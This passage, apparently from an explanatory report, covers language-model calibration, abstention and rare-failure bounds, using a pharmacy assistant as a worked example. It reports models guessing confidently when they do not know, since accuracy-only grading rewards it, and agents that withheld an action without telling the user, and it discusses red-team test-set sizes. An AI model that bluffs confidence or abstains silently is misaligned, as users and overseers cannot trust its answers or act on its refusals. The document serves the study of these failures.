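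A model can be well calibrated and still be poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Gemma model in Shen's study, got only 25.5% of the school science questions right while stating high confidence, which gave it an ECE of 0.69. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.26, because no temperature can move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling can, because it also adds the constant b, and it reduced the ECE to 0.03. AUROC remained 0.52, so the model's confidence was still almost no help in identifying which answers were right.

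Both methods need labelled data from the intended use. Guo and colleagues assumed that the fitting and test data came from the same distribution, but the best adjustment can differ greatly between tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on the school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Using the first temperature on TruthfulQA would have made the model slightly more overconfident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling only partly corrected the overconfidence of Mistral-7B, another small language model, under distribution shift.

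Labelled data can also improve discrimination if the evaluator uses it to add information to the confidence scores. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) trained a small program to predict whether an answer is right from existing confidence scores and the model's results on similar past questions. Its estimates were consistently better than the original scores, though the best type of program varied between tasks. If the pharmacy's assistant had often been wrong about children's doses, such a program could lower the confidence score of its next answer about a child's dose, which would change how the answers rank by confidence.

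Only 20 of the chain's 500 graded answers are wrong, which is too few to fit an adjustment and test it. If the chain used half the answers for fitting and half for testing, each half would contain about ten errors. It would first need to grade considerably more answers, especially about medicines, and set some aside for the test.

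## Where a model's confidence comes from and how training changes it

A language model ordinarily outputs only text, so the pharmacy chain has to choose a way to get confidences like its assistant's 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90. The methods differ in cost, in the access to the model they need, and in how post-training affects them.

### Four sources of confidence

| Source | What the deployer needs | Extra cost per answer |
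|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A service that reveals them | Almost none |
| Stated percentage | Only a line in the prompt | A few tokens |
| Agreement among repeated answers | A way to group answers by meaning | Several more full answers |
| Probe on internal activity | Access to that activity, and graded answers to train on | Almost none after training |

Token probabilities work best for multiple-choice answers. For free text, an evaluator can use a method called P(True), which takes one short extra request. The evaluator shows the model its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true".

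Agreement suits free text better. The confidence is then the share of repeated answers in the largest group with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in Nature in 2024, also takes the smaller groups into account:

H = −Σ_m P(m) ln P(m)

where P(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. Suppose six of ten answers recommend a six-hour gap between doses and four recommend a four-hour gap. The entropy is 0.67. If the other four answers had all recommended different gaps, it would be 1.23, although the largest group is 60% in both cases. Higher entropy means more scattered answers. It isn't a probability, so an evaluator has to convert it into one before checking its calibration.

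Neither version can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Repeated sampling also takes more computation, which Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, put at 100 times the usual amount on hard reasoning benchmarks. Generating ten answers to every question would multiply the pharmacy's running costs by about ten. Doing this only for the 10% of questions about medicines would roughly double them.

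A probe is a small program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. The chain rents its model, so it probably can't use a probe unless the developer provides one.

### Why pretrained models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining often produces calibration, though calibration isn't its explicit goal. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain this through the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In pretraining, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real text. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

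Suppose that on some group of questions, a base model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, counting all wordings together, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this split is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered the 70% to 60%, its average loss would fall to 0.673. Successful training should make such an easy improvement, so a well-trained base model should be close to calibrated.

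The improvement is easy only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, for example, it has to change the probability of its first token, when the wording could still be "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence. It needs some estimate of how likely it is to give each answer, but it doesn't need to identify the right one.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left. They also assumed, plausibly but without proof, that real training finds all the easy improvements. They tested the theory's predictions in more than 650 experiments on models from four families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The models answered school and competition maths problems, trivia questions and hard factual questions. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question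 and grouped them by meaning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more, so its confidence is lower.

The models were often poorly calibrated on maths when they reasoned step by step. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it in advance. Base models became underconfident on the school problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer.

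### How post-training spoils calibration

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. Later studies found the same pattern in many smaller models.

The likely reason is that post-training often rewards something other than accurate probabilities. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. It is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if it samples the answers in those proportions, but 60% of the time if it always gives the first. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes it towards always giving the first. Its repeated answers then agree completely, which suggests 100% confidence, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

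Not all post-training has this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, left the model fairly well calibrated. Preference tuning after that made it significantly miscalibrated.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how post-training affects calibration in six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used the token probabilities of all four options on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but tripled average expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.06 to 0.19. With the questions in the chat format that assistants normally use, average ECE rose to 0.22. ECE increased less in the larger model of each family. It rose from 0.06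 to 0.11 in the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma.

They also found that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. The researchers showed each model the same answers twice, once as the assistant's reply and once in the user's message, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the assistant's version, depending on how they asked.

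Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This is easy to do, and it reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points on average. However, the test asked about all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence on all answers would have reduced ECE. The pharmacy's assistant is right 96% of the time, so this method could make it underconfident. The chain would need to check whether the method also improves discrimination.

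### Internal signals and stated confidence

A model's internal activity can predict its accuracy better than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each question 50 times to measure how often they got it right. They then trained a probe to predict that rate from a model's internal activity before it began to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

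A second probe predicted the percentage the model stated when asked. Each probe assigns weights to thousands of the model's internal numbers, and these weights define a direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the Qwen model. This suggests that although the model's activity contained information about its likely accuracy, its stated percentage depended mostly on something else.

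The two signals may still be partly related, because probes can pick up overlapping information with very different weights. Miao and Ungar also used the model's average activity to compare the direction from low to high stated confidence with the direction from low to high accuracy. The similarity between these directions reached at most 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response.

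By adding or subtracting the confidence direction, the researchers could also directly move Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on maths problems anywhere from 23% to 99%. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to shift the stated confidence for each question, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. Anyone with access to a model's internal activity could presumably use the probe's estimate instead of the model's stated confidence.

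For a deployer without that access, the easiest lesson to apply is to ask for the confidence in a separate request. The evidence comes from small models, so the pharmacy should test both ways of asking on its 500 graded answers.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model with 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the confidence it stated. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

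q(2c − c²) − (1 − q)c² = 2qc − c²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of being correct, q. The expected reward is then q², so the model also earns more by answering correctly. On factual questions, training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that were confident factual errors by the strictest measure, a stated confidence above 0.7, fell from 89% to 4%.

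The same reward was less successful in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The study found that three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Training one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward lowered ECE but didn't raise AUROC. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

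Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the outputs a model produces. If the model almost never states 30% confidence, training can rarely reinforce that answer, even when it would earn a better reward. Wang and colleagues therefore added a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with examples spread across the whole range of confidence. The target for each example was halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of that attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a question in 60% of its attempts, the target was 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the targets still averaged 0.6 across attempts. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

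Post-training doesn't have to ruin confidence, then, but a deployer can't assume that a developer has used such methods.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that being calibrated and inventing facts go together in base models. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their argument begins with the idea that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training data half and half with random false ones. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

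err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- |V| is the number of plausible valid statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that they make up.

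The proof covers two kinds of sorting mistake. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If the model rejects true statements, the total probability it gives to statements at or below that threshold must match, to within δ, the probability of the rejected true statements in the training distribution. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false statements. The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mix.

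For a person's birthday, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a model sorts 10% of the test statements wrongly and δ is zero, at least about 19.5% of its output about birthdays is false, even if the training data contains no errors. For a base model δ should be small, because a large δ would mean that a simple adjustment could still reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues give much the same reason.

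For facts that follow no pattern, the bound leads to a floor that depends on how often each fact appears in training. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that had occurred only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact floor is

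err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the 20%, |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364, N is the number of training examples, and the result holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the floor is 18%. With one million it is only about 8%, so "about 20%" assumes a very large training set.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers optimise for tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three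 different wrong dates, which a check for agreement between the answers would have caught.

### How far the argument goes

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but its δ would be large because its output would look nothing like the training text. Its stated confidences could still be well calibrated, since δ concerns the probabilities of text, not the system's statements about its own accuracy.

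Such a system is of limited use as a general assistant. Other theorists, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan, have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. This trade-off may be quite tolerable in practice, judging by Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience.

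Search weakens the lower limit on errors about rare facts, because a model that can look up a medicine's leaflet doesn't have to remember it. But if the search finds nothing useful, a model graded only on right or wrong answers still scores better on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. Search also may not prevent calculation errors, such as getting a child's dose wrong when working it out from their weight. The argument for the limit treats all errors alike, so it can't show whether the remaining ones are serious.

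The part about grading is plausible but less secure than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues support it with a simple proof and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not run an experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect. Preference tuning may also contribute to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that the models used to score responses during this tuning give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that better scoring may not be enough, since their model kept stating high confidence even when the reward penalised it for doing so.

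### Confidence on very hard questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to answer the expert-level questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and to give a confidence from 0% to 100% for each answer. The models got 2.7% to 13.4% of the questions right, and their calibration errors were between 73 and 89 percentage points. This measure is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

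These numbers exaggerate how overconfident the models were in general, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Wrong answer keys may have added to the exaggeration. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected and replaced some questions.

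Newer models do better, but most are still very overconfident. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model now gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points, so higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring better calibration.

Replacing a model's confidences with random numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 100% would give a calibration error of about 29 to 34 points for models as accurate as the top twelve. Scale Labs gives a calibration error for eleven of them, and ten did worse than this. A constant, middling confidence could also beat random numbers, but it wouldn't warn users which answers were more likely to be wrong.

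Han and colleagues made this comparison for OpenAI's o3. Its error was 34 points, only slightly below the 36 that random confidences would have given, though it had looked like a big improvement on the 83 points of its predecessor, o1. The model spread its stated confidences almost evenly over the whole range, and the researchers saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy.

Low accuracy also makes overconfidence look worse. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that poorly performing models are markedly more overconfident, and compares them to people who overestimate their abilities because they know little about a subject. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that always states 90% confidence is overconfident by 80 points if it gets 10% of questions right, but by only 10 points if it gets 80% right.

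Models can also be underconfident on easy questions. Han and colleagues gave o3 the school maths problems in GSM8K. It got 96.7% right but stated an average confidence of 84%, with a calibration error of 24 points. When they also asked it to explain its confidence, the average rose to 90% and the calibration error fell to 9 points, even though o3 didn't give an explanation. Its accuracy barely changed.

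Because the pharmacy's customers mostly ask easy questions, the chain can't use results from Humanity's Last Exam to predict whether its assistant will be overconfident or underconfident. A small change to the prompt could also switch the assistant from one to the other, so the chain should settle how it words the request for a confidence before the test and measure calibration again whenever it changes that wording.

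## How to decide which answers to accept, check or withhold

The pharmacy chain can have its assistant give customers only the answers whose confidence scores reach a threshold, and abstain on the rest, which go to a pharmacist. This is called selective prediction. The assistant's coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers.

In the chain's first test, the assistant answered all 500 questions and got 4% wrong. If a pharmacist takes over the 50 answers with a confidence of 0.90, 12 of the other 450 (2.7%) are wrong. If the pharmacist also takes the 150 answers at 0.97, 3 of the remaining 300 (1%) are wrong, with a Wilson interval from 0.3% to 2.9%. Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. If the confidence scores were useless, the curve would stay at about 4% however many answers the pharmacist took.

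Temperature scaling and Platt scaling leave the answers in the same order, so they don't improve this curve, but they help the chain choose a point on it.

### Where to set the threshold

A check is worthwhile when an unchecked answer would cost more, on average, than the check:

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a check

where p is the chance that the answer is right. The chain should therefore check an answer when

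p < 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an error)

This is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1970, which Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes as optimal. If a check costs $4 and always finds the error, and an error costs $100, the threshold is 0.96. The table shows what different policies would cost at a million questions a year:

| Answers checked | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
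|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Least confident 10% | $0.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.8 million |
| Least confident 40% | $1.6 million | $0.6 million | $2.2 million |
| All | $4.0 million | $0 | $4.0 million |

With a threshold of 0.96, the pharmacist checks only the answers at 0.90, for a total of $2.8 million. The answers at 0.97 go out unchecked, although only 94% of them are right. Each costs $6 in expected errors and would have cost $4 to check, so the chain loses $2 on each of 300,000 answers, or $600,000 a year. Either temperature scaling or Platt scaling would have lowered the 0.97 to about 0.95, and the pharmacist would have checked these answers.

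The $600,000 is only a rough estimate, because the 94% comes from 150 answers. The group's true error rate could plausibly be from 3.2% to 11%. Checking the group would lose about $240,000 a year at 3.2% and save about $2.1 million a year at 11%.

A pharmacy also needs to assign different costs to different errors. If a wrong opening time costs less than $4, answers about opening times are never worth checking. If a wrong dose for a child costs $10,000, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is 0.9996. The assistant never gives a confidence that high, so a pharmacist should check every answer about children's doses.

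At night, when no pharmacist is on duty, the assistant can only give an answer or withhold it. If an unanswered question costs the chain $8, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.92, so the assistant should withhold the answers at 0.90 and give the others.

### Tests that reward abstention

A test can build the same threshold into its scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

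p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.96, a wrong answer costs 24 points. The pharmacy's costs have the same ratio. Compared with a check, leaving a right answer unchecked saves $4 and leaving a wrong one unchecked loses $96.

Ordinary accuracy sets t to zero, so guessing never lowers the score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each error loses one point, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first test wasn't because it knew less.

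Kalai and colleagues also want questions to state the scoring rule, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, every model scored below zero, worse than if it had declined every question.

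The same experiment shows that scoring models on accuracy can discourage a useful safeguard. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% when no scoring rule was stated, but raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55 when there was a stated penalty of one point for a wrong answer.

Smaller open models hardly respond to a stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. At a threshold of 0.75, adding that instruction raised abstention from 20% to 91%, so a model that abstains often may just be reacting to the wording of the prompt. Even when the prompt gave the probability that an answer was right, the models barely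 took the threshold into account.

It seems safer for the chain to apply the threshold in its own software than to ask the assistant to apply it. Raising the threshold then can't increase coverage, but the confidence scores still have to suit the questions. When Moon recalibrated scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, an external threshold of 0.75 did worse than simply giving the models the option to abstain.

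Few benchmarks had adopted this kind of scoring by late 2026. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four of the best-known tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still give no credit for abstaining. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a 4-point penalty, equivalent to a threshold of 0.8, to score assistants that search documents, but it doesn't tell the assistants about the penalty.

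The Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking from Artificial Analysis, applies the idea only in part. Version 5.0.1 gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience and 10% to accuracy on the same questions. According to VentureBeat, each counted for 6.25% in version 4, so the balance has moved towards accuracy. Most other parts of the index count only tasks completed or questions answered correctly. In one of them, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, models have to give their confidence with every answer, but it doesn't affect their score on the index.

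The hallucination component also doesn't correspond to any fixed threshold. Suppose a model gets 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and 12% wrong, and declines the rest. If it correctly answered another 1% instead of declining them, the gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, which would subtract 0.14 points. A model this accurate could therefore lose points by giving more right answers, which surely nobody intended.

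### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The standard version works as follows:

1. Collect n questions with known answers and choose an acceptable miss rate, α. Here n is 500 and α is 10%.
2. Give each question a score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
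3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff. The brackets mean rounding up, so here it is the 451st.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For a question about a missed tablet, the model might give 55% to taking it now, 35% to skipping it and 10% to taking two next time. The set would contain the first two answers. Because it contains more than one, the chain could pass the question to a pharmacist.

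The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to have any of the 501 ranks. The chance that it is among the lowest 451 is therefore 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces larger sets.

However, the guarantee holds only on average. If 10% of questions are about medicines, the sets could contain the right answer for 94% of routine questions but only 54% of medicine questions, and still average 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual question is impossible without further assumptions. The chain could run the procedure separately on medicine questions to get a guarantee for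 that group, though still only on average.

The guarantee also requires that future questions resemble the calibration questions and that the model process them in the same way. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models with a 90% target. It kept the models and the kinds of questions the same but varied the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when these settings matched those used in calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst combination gave 50.8%.

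The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to find a cutoff for every combination of settings and use the highest. This restores the guarantee for those combinations but makes the sets larger. A chain that rents its model may not know when the developer changes these settings.

### Certifying the error rate of accepted answers

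Even with a 90% guarantee for the sets, fewer than 90% of the answers customers receive may be right. Out of 100 questions, 50 might have sets with a single answer, of which 10 are wrong, and the other 50 might have larger sets that always include the right one. Then 90 of the 100 sets include the right answer, but 20% of the single answers are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aims to control the error rate among accepted answers directly.

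Shen does this with what he calls certified deferral. For each possible threshold, the method counts the n answers that reach it and the k errors among them. It then finds the upper bound r on their true error rate that solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) r^i (1 − r)^(n − i) = δ/m

where δ is the accepted chance of a false guarantee, here 5%, and m is the number of thresholds tried. Dividing by m allows for the chance that one of several thresholds looks good by luck. The method picks the lowest threshold whose bound is within the error budget. If there is none, a person has to handle every question.

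The pharmacy chain has three confidence thresholds to try. The 300 most confident answers contain 3 errors, but the upper bound on their true error rate is 3.1%. The chain could therefore certify a policy of answering 90% of questions automatically if its error limit were 5%, but no policy at all if the limit were 2%.

Shen's results were similarly sparse. He tried 11 small models on two multiple-choice tests, with 200 questions to set each threshold. With an error budget of 20%, the method certified only 3 of the 22 combinations:

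| Model and test | Questions answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With an error limit of 10%, it certified none. The first model's error rate was below 10%, but 200 questions were too few to establish this with the required certainty. Larger samples would help, and so would better models, since the ones tested have at most 14 billion parameters.

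Thresholds also didn't carry over to other questions. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Recalibrating on each test reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama 3.1 8B remained about 30 points over because its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A threshold certified on routine questions may therefore not be safe for the pharmacy chain's questions about medicines.

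### What abstention costs

Most answers that a cautious system holds back are correct. Of the pharmacy's 200 least confident answers, 183 were correct, so most customers whose questions went to a pharmacist would wait for advice the assistant could have given immediately. If the system withholds those answers altogether, some people may give up or ask a less reliable source.

A system that abstains should also tell the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act, found that in 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user. This counts as a failure in the test because the user has nothing to act on. A pharmacy assistant that withholds an answer, for example, should at least say so and explain how to reach a pharmacist.

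Human checkers also have limited time. If each check takes three minutes, checking 40% of a million answers a year takes 20,000 hours, roughly the work of 12 full-time pharmacists, while checking 10% takes three pharmacists. A pharmacy chain that needs to check 40% but has only three pharmacists to do it would have to tolerate more errors, hire more people or let the queue grow.

The calculations above assume that a check always finds the error, but a pharmacist who mostly sees correct answers may begin to approve them without reading closely. If pharmacists catch only a share d of the errors, the rule becomes

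p < 1 − cost of a check / (d × cost of an error)

If the pharmacists catch only half of the wrong answers they check (d = 0.5), the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.92, and checking the answers that are right 94% of the time costs more than it saves. Checking the least confident 10% still saves money, but $0.4 million a year instead of $1.2 million. The chain could estimate d by adding deliberately wrong answers to the pharmacists' queue and measuring the share they catch, as long as it removes any they miss before those reach a customer.

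## How to bound failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose that none of the 20 wrong answers in the pharmacy chain's first test was a severe error, one that could do serious harm. The chain then tests 3,000 more questions and again finds no severe errors. Although the observed rate is zero, the true rate may be higher.

### The rule of three

If each question independently has a chance p of producing a severe error, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

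(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the resulting bound, 3/n, the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of tests of n cases would have included at least one severe error.

The bound for 3,000 clean answers is 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 severe errors a year if customers ask a million questions. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean answers, equal to three years of questions from the chain's customers.

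Drug companies have the same problem with side effects that never appeared in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require companies to bound such risks with the rule of three, and the rule also works for subgroups. If 300 of the chain's 3,000 questions were about children's doses, the bound for those questions would be 1%.

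The chain can get a tighter bound by testing only where severe errors can happen. Suppose only questions about medicines, which are 10% of the total, can lead to severe errors. If all 3,000 test questions are about medicines and none of the answers has a severe error, the bound is 0.1% of medicine questions, or 0.01% of all questions, which is 100 severe errors a year. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary software by proving mathematically that most inputs can't cause a failure and sampling only from the rest. The chain has no proof that its other questions are safe. A wrong opening time, for instance, could stop someone from collecting an urgent prescription.

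### How small chances add up

Over N questions, the chance of at least one severe error is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

If p is one in a million and N is a million, this is 63%. The expected number of severe errors is one, but about 37% of such years would have none and 26% would have two or more. The table shows other rates, again at a million questions a year:

| Chance per question | Expected severe errors a year | Chance of at least one | Clean tests needed to show it |
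|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 300 million |

Developers have far more messages to worry about than the pharmacy does. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a 1 in 100 million chance per message would happen about 25 times a day, compared with about once a century at the pharmacy.

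### What a clean test assumes

Most publicly available safety tests are too small to catch rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight sets of test prompts, including AdvBench, which has 520. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without giving any harmful response. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets had 2,100. For failures as common as one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets had at least that many.

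These calculations assume independent questions. Related questions provide less evidence, as they do for ordinary error rates. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the chain's 3,000 questions were 300 questions in ten wordings each, and ρ were 0.1, they would count as about 1,580 independent questions, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.19%.

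The dependence can also be harder to see. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined how to judge a nuclear plant's protection software after tests with no failures. They found that assuming independence can make the assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) suggests that this could happen if the procedure that generates the tests never produces the inputs that cause failures. If the assistant gives dangerous doses only when a parent leaves out the child's weight, and employees always include it in their test questions, 3 million of those questions would miss the problem just as 3,000 would.

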